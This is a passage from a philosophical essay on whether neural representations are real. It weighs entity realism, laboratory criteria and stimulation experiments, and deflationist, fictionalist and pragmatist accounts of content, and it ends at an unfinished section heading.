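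Hacking's view appeals to people who worry that many successful theories have turned out to be false. Nobody ever used phlogiston as a tool, so Hacking doesn't have to explain why chemists were wrong to believe in it. The drawback is that his list of real things is rather short. Miller notes in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* that it includes electrons, protons and photons but not neutrinos or black holes. On Sidzińska's reading, being able to manipulate something is enough reason to believe in it but isn't required, so black holes may still exist.

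Miller also finds Hacking's argument surprisingly hard to state. Hacking might mean that physicists' success with electrons would be a miracle if electrons didn't exist. That argument is respectable, but it is an inference to the best explanation, and Hacking said he wasn't inferring electrons from success. Or he might mean that physicists ought to believe in electrons because they can't do their experiments without treating them as real. But religious people must believe in God to make sense of what they do, and that gives the rest of us no reason to believe. The first version seems stronger. It also makes Hacking less unusual, since he then differs from other scientific realists mainly in the kind of success he demands.

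Many critics deny that we can believe in an entity without believing a theory about it. To use electrons we have to know what they do, and David Resnik argues that we can know this only if our theories of them are at least roughly true. Stathis Psillos says that accepting an entity and accepting a description of it are the same process. Alan Musgrave compares Hacking's view to believing in hobgoblins with no idea what they are like or what they do.

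Drayson describes two attempts to repair the view. Matthias Egg distinguishes an entity's detectable properties, which instruments can measure, from its auxiliary properties, which it has only according to a theoretical model. For Egg, experiments justify belief in an entity if we can infer the entity from its detectable properties. Bence Nanay distinguishes single cases from general types. An experiment can show that this spray changed the charge on this ball, but we need a theory to say what sprays of that type do in general.

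### Six criteria for a neural representation

Thomson and Piccinini think neuroscientists can now record and alter representations with methods that don't depend on the philosophical dispute about them. They compare this to how anatomists established the neuron. In the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether nerve fibres formed one continuous network or belonged to separate cells. Better stains and the electron microscope settled the matter, and people could check that these methods worked without first deciding who was right about nerves.

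To recognise a representation in the laboratory, one has to know what counts as one. They give two definitions, both of them versions of teleosemantics:

- **Sensory:** a state *S* represents that *P* if a function of the system that produces *S* is to produce it so that *S* carries information that *P* and can guide the agent's behaviour with respect to *P*.
- **Motor:** a state *S* represents that *P* if a function of the system that produces *S* is to produce it so that *S* causes *P*.

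A sensory representation describes how things are, so it is false if things aren't that way. A motor representation is more like a command. If you try to lift a barbell and your muscles are too tired, the command is fine but your body fails to carry it out.

From these definitions they derive six criteria. For a sensory representation:

1. The signal carries information about some state outside the system.
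2. A range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar outside states.
3. The system uses the signals to guide behaviour.

For a motor representation:

4. The signal correlates with a future state of the environment, which here includes the body.
5. A range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar future states.
6. The signals cause movements that bring those future states about.

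Recordings can show that a signal meets the criteria about information and mapping. In one study, monkeys moved a hand in eight directions while researchers recorded from single neurons in the motor cortex. A given neuron fired most before movements in one direction, such as leftward. Recordings aren't enough for criteria 3 and 6, because the experimenter has to show that the signal has an effect. When researchers stimulate a spot in a monkey's motor cortex very briefly, a muscle twitches. If they keep the current on for about half a second and leave the monkey free to move, it may bring its hand to its mouth or reach out as if to grasp something.

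A sensory signal can meet the criteria even when nothing is stimulating the corresponding part of the eye. The retina has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. Matsumoto and Komatsu recorded from the primary visual cortex of capuchin monkeys and found cells with an orderly map of the space inside the blind spot, apparently filled in from what was visible around its edges. This finding conflicts with Dennett's argument that the brain ignores the gap.

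Thomson and Piccinini conclude that representations are as real as neurons, relying heavily on the agreement among many different techniques. Hacking made a similar argument about microscopes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, he took the appearance of the same pattern of dots under ordinary, fluorescence, electron and acoustic microscopes as evidence that the dense bodies in cells are real. The comparison is only partly helpful because the neuroscientists' techniques agree about which cells are active and what they affect, but none of them measures content.

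The electrical activity in a muscle fibre seems to meet criteria 4 to 6, since it correlates with the coming movement, varies systematically with it and causes it. Thomson and Piccinini deny that muscles represent anything, because they take the representation to be the command that the brain constructs in light of the animal's goals. This is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the three criteria. It comes from the definitions, which refer to a system's functions and restrict *S* to states of a "representational system".

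### Changing what a monkey judges and what a mouse fears

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome (1990) stimulated V5 in rhesus monkeys while the monkeys watched moving dots. V5 neurons that prefer similar directions of motion sit together in columns, so a small current at one spot excites mostly cells that favour the same direction. The monkeys reported the dots' direction with an eye movement, and the current shifted their answers towards the direction that the stimulated cells preferred.

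This is much better evidence for criterion 3 than a recording. If V5 had carried information about motion that the monkey never used, the current would have made no difference. A current that merely disturbed the monkey should have made it less accurate, without favouring the direction to which the stimulated cells responded. V5 also seems to matter for seeing motion and not just for moving the eyes. When Newsome and a colleague inactivated it with a chemical, monkeys became very bad at judging motion but did as well as ever at other visual tasks. This makes it less likely that the current just pushed the eyes to one side.

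Ramirez and colleagues (2013) did something similar with memory, using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. They genetically tagged cells that were active while mice were in one chamber. Later, in a different chamber, they used light to activate those cells while shocking the mice's feet. When the mice returned to the first chamber, they froze in fear, although they had never received a shock there.

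The mice acted as if something bad had happened in that chamber when it hadn't, and Thomson and Piccinini report this as a "false memory implant". But a behaviourist could describe the result as conditioning. The experimenters paired activity in certain cells with a shock, the chamber set off the same activity again, and the mice responded as they would to a bell that had come before a shock. On this description, the cells now have different effects, but nothing in the mouse is false. The experiment shows that those cells help to link the chamber with fear, but not that they stand for the chamber.

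### Reaching for matchboxes and cups

In *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, Nanay (2019) applies Hacking's test to human action. He gives two criteria for believing in a representation. Criterion A is that changes in the mental state directly influence observable behaviour. Criterion B is that we can't straightforwardly explain those changes in behaviour as the nonrepresentational processing of sensory input. Criterion B is meant to stop us from seeing representations everywhere. For example, the snow buttercup turns to follow the sun, but botanists understand the mechanism well and can explain it without supposing that the plant represents the sun's position.

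Nanay's example is the motor representation, an often unconscious state that represents the size, shape and position of the object a person is about to pick up. In several experiments, the target moved or changed size while people were reaching for it. They corrected their movements but almost never noticed the change. Nanay takes this to show that motor representations meet criterion A.

Nanay's example for criterion B is an experiment with matchboxes. In Britain, a box of Swan Vestas is 25% larger than a box of Scottish Bluebell. McIntosh and Lashley (2008) made a Bluebell box the size of a Swan box, and a Swan box the size of a Bluebell box. People opened their hands less for the enlarged Bluebell box than for a real Swan box, and more for the shrunken Swan box than for a real Bluebell box. The boxes in each pair were the same size, so something about the familiar brand must have affected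 the grip. Nanay argues that people combine what they see with stored information about matchboxes, and that this is more than processing the input. He concedes that a determined opponent might treat the effect as a learned response to the colours on the box.

Nanay thinks another case is harder to explain without representations. You look at a cup, close your eyes and count to ten. Before you reach for it, a friend says she has moved it ten centimetres to the left. You can still pick it up fairly well. To do this, you have to combine a visual memory of where the cup was relative to your body with what your friend said. Nanay sees no way to explain how two such different pieces of information could combine unless they are representations.

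This argument is persuasive but limited. Hutto and Myin already accept that people who have learned a language have thoughts with content, so they could accept the case of the cup without changing their view of monkeys or mice. Nanay himself says the argument supports motor representations and the kind of imagery that guides your hand to the cup, but leaves open whether there are beliefs and desires.

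### Drayson's reply

Drayson thinks all these experiments support representations in the ordinary way, as evidence for theories that posit them. She begins with observation. Much of our knowledge of maps in the human brain comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. To make an image, researchers subtract readings taken during one task from those taken during another and average over many scans. The colours show how likely it is that an area was active, not how active it was. Interpreting such an image requires a good deal of theory.

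A microelectrode is a better case, because it measures a neuron's voltage directly, and we might reasonably call that observing neural activity. But Thomson and Piccinini agree that not all neural activity is representational, and they identify the activity that is by applying criteria from a theory of what representations are. On Drayson's account, the scientist observes the firing and its correlation with motion, and infers that the firing represents the motion.

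She points out that they sometimes describe their own reasoning as inference. Their argument about working memory uses a theorem called the data processing inequality. Suppose a stimulus *X* affects behaviour *Z* only by way of an internal state *Y*. Then

*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≥ *I*(*X*; *Z*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If a light flashes at one of eight equally likely places and a monkey always looks at the right one several seconds later, its behaviour carries three bits of information about the light. So some state of the monkey must have carried at least three bits during the wait. Thomson and Piccinini say that this kind of reasoning, together with well-designed experiments, lets us infer that working memory is representational. The theorem itself proves only that the information was there. Tree rings carry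 information as well.

Drayson also doubts that observation would change as much as they suggest. They say that representations are no longer "mere theoretical posits". But this strengthens the case for representations only if things we have observed deserve more belief than things our best theories posit, as empiricists think. Piccinini has confirmed to her that he is a scientific realist, and scientific realists already accept well-supported posits as real.

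Her objection to Nanay is simpler. In his experiments, the researchers moved a target or swapped a matchbox, saw the person's hand do something different, and inferred that a representation had changed in between. They manipulated only the person's surroundings, whereas Hacking's physicists manipulated the electrons themselves by spraying them onto the niobium ball. Her objection seems right, and it also applies to the cup, since the friend only speaks.

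Drayson accepts that the current in Salzman's monkey experiment acted directly on the cells and had a specific effect on behaviour. But she argues that the experimenters changed the cells' firing, and that it takes a theory of content to say they thereby changed a representation of leftward motion. In Egg's terms, the firing rate is a detectable property of the neurons and their content is an auxiliary one. An opponent of representations can therefore accept every result in Salzman's paper and still deny that the cells represent anything.

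She adds that even the idea of a vehicle is a problem. Calling two bursts of firing the same vehicle means that they belong to one type, whose instances the rest of the brain treats alike. But on Nanay's own revised version of entity realism, experiments alone give evidence only about single cases.

### Looking for maps in the brain

In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin (2024) supposes for the sake of argument that representations would be observable if they were real parts of the brain's machinery, then looks for them and finds none. He is arguing against philosophers, including Piccinini, who think that brains represent things by resembling them, as a map resembles a piece of land, and that this resemblance is part of the mechanism.

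He adopts a standard set of conditions for such "structural representations". The vehicle must be structurally similar to its target, and this similarity must guide action towards the target. The similarity must be able to guide action even when the target isn't affecting the vehicle, as a map of Tokyo helps someone in Buenos Aires plan a trip. The system must also be able to detect errors. Structural similarity here is stricter than Shea's structural correspondence, because each relevant part of a single vehicle must pair with just one part of the target.

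A single neuron does not qualify, because there is no obvious way to divide its response into parts that stand for parts of anything. Maps in the cortex look more promising. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in view, and a strip of cortex that processes touch is laid out roughly like a body. But Facchin argues that this layout does not affect behaviour, because the animal would behave exactly as before if we could move the cells around while keeping all their connections.

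He supports this with an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues (2016), who fitted rats with infrared sensors connected to the part of the brain that normally registers touch. Rats whose connections didn't follow the layout of the body map learned more slowly than rats whose connections did, but they eventually did just as well. Thomson and Piccinini cite the same study for nearly the opposite purpose. They say that if the connections are scrambled after a rat has learned to use the device, the rat is disoriented. The two claims are compatible, because the rat depends on a stable correspondence between sensors and cells, and it doesn't much matter where in the cortex the cells are. This counts against treating the layout as a map, but not against saying that the rat uses what the cells indicate.

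The place cells in a rat's hippocampus are harder for Facchin to dismiss, because the relevant relation is which cells activate which, and changing that would change what the rat does. He objects that place cells don't correspond one to one with places, since they also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. Almost every cortical map lacks a one-to-one correspondence too. In the motor cortex, for example, the number of sites that control more than one limb increases as young animals get better at moving.

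Facchin argues that the whole range of patterns a population of cells can produce can't be the vehicle of a structural representation, even though similar patterns often go with similar stimuli. The patterns occur at different times, and things that never exist together can't be parts of one physical vehicle. The set of patterns is an abstraction, so it can't cause anything in the brain. He concludes that believers in structural representations must give up either the representations or the claim that explanations in neuroscience describe real mechanisms.

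Facchin's case is strongest against the idea that cortical maps work because of their shape, and weaker as a reason to doubt representations in general. Shea counts a collection of states as a structural representation if the relations among them stand for relations among things in the world, and doesn't require a single vehicle with parts. Facchin rejects this definition, but in an appendix he allows that individual states might get their content from their place in such a collection. Thomson and Piccinini's second and fifth criteria require nothing stricter than this.

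He also looks mainly at how neurons respond to stimuli and largely sets aside spontaneous brain activity, because it is hard to say what that activity is about. That may be a fair method, but it leaves out the sequences in which place cells fire while a rat rests, which are among the best candidates for a map that the animal is using.

### Whether electrons would pass the same test

Drayson allows the entity realist some background theory, as long as experiments can reach the properties that the experimenters manipulate. A standard that allowed no theory would be unfair, because electrons would fail it too. The physicists who sprayed the niobium ball with electrons to lower its charge had to know that electrons are negatively charged. The remaining question is whether content is enough like charge to meet Drayson's standard.

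One of her arguments seems too strict. She says that if experiments tell us only about single cases, they can't show that two bursts of firing are the same type of vehicle. But by the same reasoning, they couldn't show that two particles are both electrons, and nobody could have designed PEGGY II without relying on what electrons do in general. Most people who find Hacking convincing would rather drop the restriction to single cases than give up their belief in electrons.

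The argument about content is better, but there is a possible reply. Hacking claimed that we can believe in electrons without accepting any *particular* theory of them, and perhaps the same is true of content. Theories based on information, function and structure could all imply that the cells Salzman stimulated represent motion in a certain direction, or something close to it. That could serve as a home truth. It also led to a prediction that could have failed, since stimulating a cell that responds to motion in one direction won't necessarily shift a monkey's judgement toward that direction.

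But Egan and Hutto and Myin can accept the same results and still deny that the cells have such content independently of our interests. Content also differs from charge if it depends on history. If lightning produced a copy of one of the monkeys, as in the Swampman story, the same current would bias the copy's answers in the same way. On a theory that ties content to history, the copy's cells don't represent anything yet, so the experiment comes out the same with or without content. If we took away the electrons' charge, however, spraying them would no longer change the ball. On a theory that doesn't depend on history, the copy's cells might represent motion too, and content would then be more like charge. But, as Drayson more or less says, we can't tell which theory is right by stimulating the cells.

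The monkey experiment also differs from the niobium one in its purpose. Salzman and his colleagues were testing whether activity in V5 affects what a monkey judges, whereas Hacking's physicists had finished testing hypotheses about electrons and were using them to study something else. Research on memory may be nearer to what Hacking had in mind. Drayson mentions optogenetic work in which experimenters track individual memory traces and use them to study how the brain stores, retrieves and consolidates memories. If that work continues to succeed, it will be hard to deny that the traces exist as physical states that the brain uses. However, the researchers pick out the cells by when they were active, which does not require a view on what the cells mean.

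One objection to Hacking that Sidzińska lists is that people can manipulate things that aren't real. The "holes" in a semiconductor may be an example. A hole is a place where an electron is missing, and engineers move holes through a crystal as though they were positive particles. Their success doesn't settle whether a hole is a thing in its own right or a convenient way to describe what the electrons are doing. Similarly, a deflationist can accept that the current changed the cells and the monkeys' answers, but say that "leftward motion" may be our way of keeping track of the connection.

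## Content as a gloss, a fiction or an idealisation

Frances Egan has developed this deflationist view furthest, most recently in a 2025 book that she summarises in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. She thinks the states that neuroscientists call representations are real and have effects. But she denies that any special relation connects these states to what they represent, and she thinks the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. Other philosophers also want to keep talking about representations while claiming less for them, but they disagree about how much less.

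### Egan's adding device

Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, starts with a machine that adds. To describe it as an adder, we need two mappings. The realisation function, *f*ᴿ, groups the machine's physical conditions into the states that matter for what it does. In an electronic adder, for example, every voltage between four and five volts might count as the same state. The interpretation function, *f*ᴵ, then assigns a number to each state. The machine adds if, whenever it is in states *s*₁ and *s*₂, they cause a state *s*₃ such that

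*f*ᴵ(*s*₃) = *f*ᴵ(*s*₁) + *f*ᴵ(*s*₂).

The states we interpret as 2 and 3 cause the state we interpret as 5, while the numbers themselves don't cause anything. The states are the vehicles, and they would have the same effects if nobody had ever interpreted them.

Egan thinks computational theories of the brain work like this. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of the visual system computes

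∇²(*G* ∗ *I*),

where *I* is the light intensity at each point of the image, *G* ∗ *I* is a blurred copy of the image with less noise, and ∇² adds up the second derivatives in the two directions. The result passes through zero where the brightness changes most steeply, which is often at the edge of an object. But the formula doesn't mention objects. Coelho Mollo (2017), in *Content Pragmatism Defended*, points out that the mechanism would compute the same function if its inputs came from sound waves.

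The theory proper, as Egan calls it, includes the mathematical function, the steps by which the brain computes it and the structures involved. It also has an "ecological component", facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as which internal states reliably occur with which things outside. She argues that this is enough to explain why the animal usually sees where things are, and why it sometimes fails. A scientist who adds that a state represents an edge is giving a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain. The gloss also helps people follow what happens inside the system.

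Her view of the numbers is less clear. In a set of slides, Egan (2018) called them "mathematical contents" and said we should be straightforwardly realist about them, but in her summary of the book she sees little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector. Coelho Mollo would drop mathematical content altogether, which seems better. Egan herself compares the numbers to a scale of measurement, as Orlandi notes in reviewing the book, and weighing seven grams doesn't make a stone about the number seven.

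### The frog and the fly

When a fly passes a frog, a state of the frog's visual system makes its tongue shoot out. Philosophers who tie content to biological function have variously proposed that this state represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. It is hard to see how evolution could settle which of these it represents, since the things that fed the frog's ancestors were usually all three. Egan adds a stranger candidate from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, an undetached part of a fly, which would have done the frog just as much good because it always arrives with the rest of the fly.

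She concludes that the choice depends on what the scientist wants to explain:

- "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment.
- "Food" suits an account of how catching prey helps the frog survive.
- "Small dark moving thing" suits an account of how its visual mechanism works.

Scientists can't choose just any content, however. Egan says that interpreting a system's states as share prices would be justified only if the states followed the market, which would almost certainly require a causal connection. Several things correlate with the frog's state, and scientists choose among them according to their purposes.

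This gives Egan a simple answer to the disjunction problem. Once a scientist has settled on "fly", the frog misrepresents whenever it goes into the state and there is no fly. If it snaps at a lead pellet, it has made a mistake on the reading "fly" but not on the reading "small dark moving thing". Many people will feel that the frog has got something wrong whichever reading we choose, because it has swallowed lead. Egan can agree that the frog has failed to feed itself, which we can say without mentioning content. She only has to deny that there is a further fact about whether its visual system was mistaken.

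### Whether neuroscientists use content as a gloss

William Bechtel objects that neuroscientists don't add content as a gloss at the end of their research. After the discovery of place cells in the 1970s, researchers found other cells in rats that respond to head direction or to boundaries. Bechtel says this research aimed to find out which processes carry content and what that content is.

Egan replies that the real achievement was to discover what makes each cell fire and how its firing affects behaviour. In her view, saying that the cell "represents" head direction then adds nothing of theoretical significance. She agrees that talk of content can guide early research, as when a vision scientist refers to "whatever represents edges" before anyone knows what that is. Coelho Mollo defends her by arguing that researchers begin with a task, such as finding the way home, which they have to describe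 in terms of the animal's surroundings, so they naturally describe the mechanism in those terms too.

Michael Rescorla raises a more difficult example for Egan. Bayesian theories of perception describe how the visual system combines its expectations with sensory input to estimate, say, an object's shape. Rescorla argues that these theories identify perceptual states *as* estimates of particular shapes, so removing the content would remove the theory. Egan answers that the theories don't yet specify which internal structures do the estimating, and that without these vehicles they aren't committed to representations at all. Her reply is weak as things stand. If scientists can currently state a good theory only in terms of content, then content explains something. Egan is confident that later theories will do without it, but nobody has written those theories yet.

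### Fictionalism

A fictionalist goes further and says that no brain state literally represents anything, although it is useful to talk as if some did. Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, grants the view's appeal. Fictionalists seem to avoid the hard problem of explaining content in natural terms, since on their view the brain has no content to explain. Unlike eliminativists, they can also keep a way of talking that scientists find useful. But he raises two serious objections.

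His first is that fictionalists don't escape the problem of naturalising representations. One can see why this might be so. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, it is true that Holmes lives in Baker Street because Conan Doyle wrote that he does. Nobody wrote the story about the brain, yet neuroscientists treat some attributions of content as correct and others as wrong. A fictionalist has to say which facts about the brain make it correct, within the story, to say that a cell represents leftward rather than upward motion, which is close to the question the fictionalist hoped to avoid. Telling a story also requires a mind, and the storyteller's thoughts presumably have content.

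Sprevak's second objection is that fictional representations can't explain what cognitive science needs them to explain. Sherlock Holmes can't be the reason a real murder was solved, because he doesn't exist. Likewise, an accurate map can explain how a rat finds its food only if the rat really has one.

A fictionalist could answer with an idea from Kendall Walton's work on make-believe. If children are pretending that tree stumps are bears, a child who shouts that there are three bears in the thicket is telling the others something true about stumps. Similarly, a neuroscientist who talks about representations may be keeping track of real events in the brain. This shows how a fiction can be useful, but a fictionalist who gives this answer concedes the objection, because the brain events now explain the rat's behaviour and the representations don't. We would also need to know why, in the rest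 of cognitive science but not here, a theory's success is good evidence that the things it posits exist.

Egan insists that she isn't a fictionalist, because fictional objects can't cause anything and representations are supposed to. She compares vehicles to genes. Biologists group various chemical structures as genes by the proteins they help produce, and nobody thinks this makes genes fictional.

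### Representation as an idealised model

Coelho Mollo's *Deflationary Realism* (2020) offers another way to make a weaker claim about internal representations. On this account, people first understood representation through public examples such as maps and sentences, and cognitive scientists then extended this model of how representations explain things to the brain. The model fits the brain only partially, as the ideal gas model fits real gases.

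In the commentary *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, Coelho Mollo says that philosophers have created some of their own difficulties by pressing the comparison with things like road signs too far. A road sign has a fairly exact meaning, and identifiable people put it up and read it. If the model of representation is an idealisation, we shouldn't be alarmed when we can't find an exact content for a frog's state or identify which part of its brain is the reader. He still counts himself a realist, because he thinks the model captures, to a very good approximation, central features of how cognition works.

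In *The Idealized Mind*, Kirchhoff (2025) also combines idealisation with scientific realism, but he says that the idealised terms in models of the mind have no counterpart in reality. This is something of a problem for Coelho Mollo, because a deflationary realist should be able to say what representations idealise. An ideal gas, for example, idealises real gases, and we can say how they differ from it. Coelho Mollo's best answer is that representations idealise the relation between an animal's internal states and the things it deals with, which he takes to be what cognitive scientists set out to explain.

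Mazviita Chirimuuta agrees that scientists borrow from public representations, but she declines to say whether neural representations exist. In *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024), she asks how the borrowing helps scientists. When a cell in visual cortex fires, its causes include the cells that feed into it, the cells that feed into those, events in the retina, and the edge of the table that the animal is looking at. Cognitive neuroscientists mostly care about the table, and saying that the cell represents an edge lets them skip everything in between. She compares this with explaining why a warbler migrates on a certain day either by a change in its hormones or by the food at its destination, which is why the species migrates at all.

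Coelho Mollo has three objections to this. He thinks philosophers agree more than Chirimuuta allows about how to explain content, since many accept some combination of causal relations and biological functions. He also doubts that representational explanations are meant to simplify. In his view, explaining how an animal deals with its surroundings requires describing its relations to them, and the details in between belong to a different question. Finally, he finds her neutrality odd because she grants that representations are very fruitful posits that appear in many successful explanations. He takes this to be a strong reason to believe in them, at least cautiously.

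In her reply on the same page, Chirimuuta says that scientists leave out the intermediate causes for the purpose he describes, so the two hardly differ on the second point. She stays neutral because believing in neural representations has usually meant trying to explain them in terms of some supposedly more basic science, and she thinks neuroscientists are entitled to their own concepts without such an explanation. If she had to commit herself, she would rather treat representation as a basic relation that doesn't need one. Coelho Mollo agrees that neuroscientists may talk about representations whether or not anyone has explained content in other terms, but he thinks trying to explain it can be worthwhile because it may show how representations are related to other things that scientists posit.

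### What the notion does for scientists

Perhaps philosophers should stop asking what representations are. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, suggests asking, each time someone uses the notion, what they want it for. She separates four uses:

1. The thoughts and experiences that a person can report, which neuroscientists are trying to explain.
2. Patterns of neural activity that vary with something of interest. Here "representation" is a convenient term for complicated physical events.
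3. Signals that carry information for some user. This use might connect facts about wiring with facts about behaviour.
4. A scheme that assigns physical configurations to a whole class of contents, as a code does.

A single passage in a textbook can switch between them. Cao's broader view is that the representations we attribute to a system depend partly on what happens inside it and partly on how we probe it and what interests us. That makes her more of a pragmatist than Egan, who holds that at least the vehicles don't depend on anyone's interests.

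Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* explains in more detail what the notion is good for. Someone who found a computer on a beach and tried to work out how it operates would probably call some voltages 1 and others 0, then look for parts that behave like logical operations. They would be using logic as a model of the wiring. Historians did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose gears calculated the movements of the sun and moon. They understand one pin-and-slot arrangement by comparing it with an irregularity in the moon's motion.

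Richmond thinks neuroscientists do the same with the brain. Suppose a mouse runs three metres east and then four metres north. The shortest way home is five metres, roughly south-west. In general, if the parts of its journey are the vectors *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the way home is

−(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ).

This is a fact about space, but if the mouse reliably takes the shortest way home, something in its brain must derive the route from the journey, and the formula is a good first model of that process. By saying that cells "represent" distances and directions, researchers can use the structure of the environment to model the brain. The mouse will sometimes go wrong because it is tired or distracted. For Richmond, calling these errors misrepresentations is a way of setting them aside, unless they reveal something interesting about the mechanism.

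Richmond denies that this is antirealism, since he hasn't argued that the property of being a representation doesn't exist, only that we can understand the explanations without it. He also doesn't offer the account as a definition. It would be a bad one, because one mouse's hippocampus is an excellent model of another's but doesn't represent it. A realist will still want to know why geometry models a mouse's brain so well. Richmond's answer is partly that mice evolved to get around in space, and many realists would start their own explanation with the same point.

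### Whether the middle ground is stable

Egan is a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think she can't be both. To identify vehicles, experimenters choose something like a cue or a stimulus feature, look for neural activity that correlates with it, and provisionally say that the activity represents it. They then revise their account of the vehicle, which may begin as the firing rate of one cell and end as the timing of its spikes or the activity of a whole population. If researchers need content to decide what the vehicles are, it seems arbitrary to include the vehicles in the theory and leave the content out.

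For example, Sofroniew and colleagues found the "desperate" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging over stories about desperation, so they used the content to find the vehicle.

Egan could reply, as she did to Bechtel, that how scientists discover something needn't be part of their theory of it. Mace and Roskies expect this reply and call it a verbal manoeuvre. It is more than that if researchers, once they have found the vehicles, can identify them by their causes and effects alone, which may sometimes be possible. But when Burnston asked whether the monkeys judging coloured dots had one vehicle, two or three, the causal facts seemed to allow several answers. If researchers can settle the number only by appealing to their interest in motion or colour, then Mace and Roskies are right. They expect Egan's view to become either pragmatism about vehicles as well, which they associate with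 Cao and Chirimuuta, or full realism.

A commenter on Egan's summary of her book raises a related problem about the ecological component. A frog's internal state correlates with countless things, and a theory can mention only a few of them. The commenter asks how a scientist can choose the relevant ones without already interpreting the state. Egan answers that the scientist starts with an ability that needs explaining, such as catching prey, and tests which things in the environment correlate with success. This requires hypotheses about what the state tracks, but no prior view of what it means. The commenter replies that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation. Egan grants that we describe the ability in terms that involve content, but denies that the explanation must do so.

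She seems to be right about the frog, since we can count how often its tongue hits a fly without deciding what anything in its head is about. The objection is stronger for an ability like understanding a sentence, where it is hard to define success without mentioning meaning.

Ramsey also thinks deflationism is unstable, and recommends realism instead. One of his worries is that a theory of representation might explain representation away. On Egan's account, a vehicle differs from a mere causal relay because somebody has assigned it a content. Since the assignment is only a gloss, nothing in the brain distinguishes the two. Egan accepts that what remains may look like relays, and says good reductions look like this. For example, when biochemists explained life without a vital force, some people felt that life itself had disappeared.

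The comparison doesn't help her as much as she thinks. Biologists still believe that a frog is alive and a stone isn't, whatever anyone's purposes are. Representations could likewise remain real after a successful reduction. So her case for treating content as a gloss has to rest on indeterminacy, the fact that nothing seems to settle whether the content is "fly" or "food".

Orlandi, siding with Ramsey, finds that argument unpersuasive. We may be unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends on our interests. It also doesn't help the argument that the same kind of state could have had a different content elsewhere, since the same sort of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge and still measure something definite in each use. This seems right, though it supports a weaker realism than some realists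 want. If the facts rule out "share prices" but don't decide between "fly" and "food", then there is a fact about content, but it is rather imprecise.

Ramsey's full realism also sets a high standard for calling a state a representation. Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that Ramsey and John Krakauer have argued that neuroscientists often lose nothing by calling a state a causal mediator instead. They want better evidence that a state is a representation, for example about how later and more complex computations use it. Ramsey's realism therefore leaves open how many representations there are.

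Deflationists also face pressure from eliminativists. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if talk of representations is only convenient labelling, the main reason for positing them is gone. Egan is somewhat sympathetic to this argument, and says that representation and content will eventually drop out of a naturalistic account of our abilities. In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Chirimuuta thinks Egan should resist it, because if scientific explanations include only causes from the start, the absence of meanings from them is not a discovery and gives us no reason to doubt that people's thoughts are about things.

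### When two researchers disagree

Suppose one researcher says the frog's state represents flies, and another says it represents small dark moving things. The gloss, fiction and idealisation views have different implications for their dispute.

| View | Who is right? | What would help to settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full realism (Ramsey) | At most one of them, unless the content is too indefinite to separate the two | Facts about how the frog uses the state, and perhaps about its history |
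| Deflationism (Egan) | Possibly both, if they are explaining different things | Asking what each is trying to explain |
| Fictionalism | Neither, taken literally | Seeing which story is more useful |
| Deflationary realism (Coelho Mollo) | Both may be approximately right | Possibly nothing, since the model may be more exact than the frog |
| Pragmatism (Cao) | It depends on how they probed the frog and what they want the notion for | Checking that they mean the same thing by "represents" |
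| Neutrality about existence (Chirimuuta) | Left open | Asking which outside cause matters to the explanation |
| Asking only what the notion does (Richmond) | Whoever has the better model of the mechanism | Further experiments on what the frog does and how |

Many real disagreements can be settled without choosing between these views. Neuroscientists once debated whether place cells represent where a rodent is or which way it intends to turn, since their activity correlated with both. Richmond reports that the correlation with intention existed only because the animals drift to one side of the path when they are about to turn. That favours location, and Egan could accept the result as readily as Ramsey. The frog is different because everyone already agrees about what makes it snap, and feeding it more pellets wouldn't show whether it takes them for flies.

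## Whether a representational claim names a cause or describes a capacity

The disagreement about the frog is over the content of a single state, but people can also disagree about whether a system represents a rule. English speakers say "red car" and not "car red", and a linguist may explain this by saying that they know a rule about adjectives. This could mean that something in a speaker's brain corresponds to the rule and causes the word order, or only that speakers reliably put the words in that order. In the second case, the linguist has described a capacity, something speakers can do, but not how they do it.

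### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Gilbert Ryle defended the capacity reading in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if something hit it, not to report a hidden event inside it. Ryle thought that many statements about what people know or believe are like this. He also argued that people can't always act intelligently by first consulting a rule. A chess player can consult the rules of good play cleverly or stupidly, so consulting them intelligently would require first consulting another rule, and so on forever.

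The regress shows that people must sometimes act well without consulting anything. A stored rule could still be causing what they do, since a pocket calculator executes its instructions without first deciding how to apply them.

Quine (1972), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, raised a harder problem for linguists by imagining Danish schoolboys who learn English, some from one grammar book and some from another. The books give different rules that yield exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, both grammars also fit native speakers equally well, but neither guides them because they learned neither.

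Two different grammars can produce the phrases "good", "very good", "very very good" and so on. One puts "very" in front of a finished phrase. The other first makes a string of "verys" and then adds "good". Noam Chomsky held that rules can guide speakers who can't state them, and that one of two such grammars may be right about a speaker and the other wrong. Quine asked what evidence there could be for this.

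### A hundred sentences and twenty-one axioms

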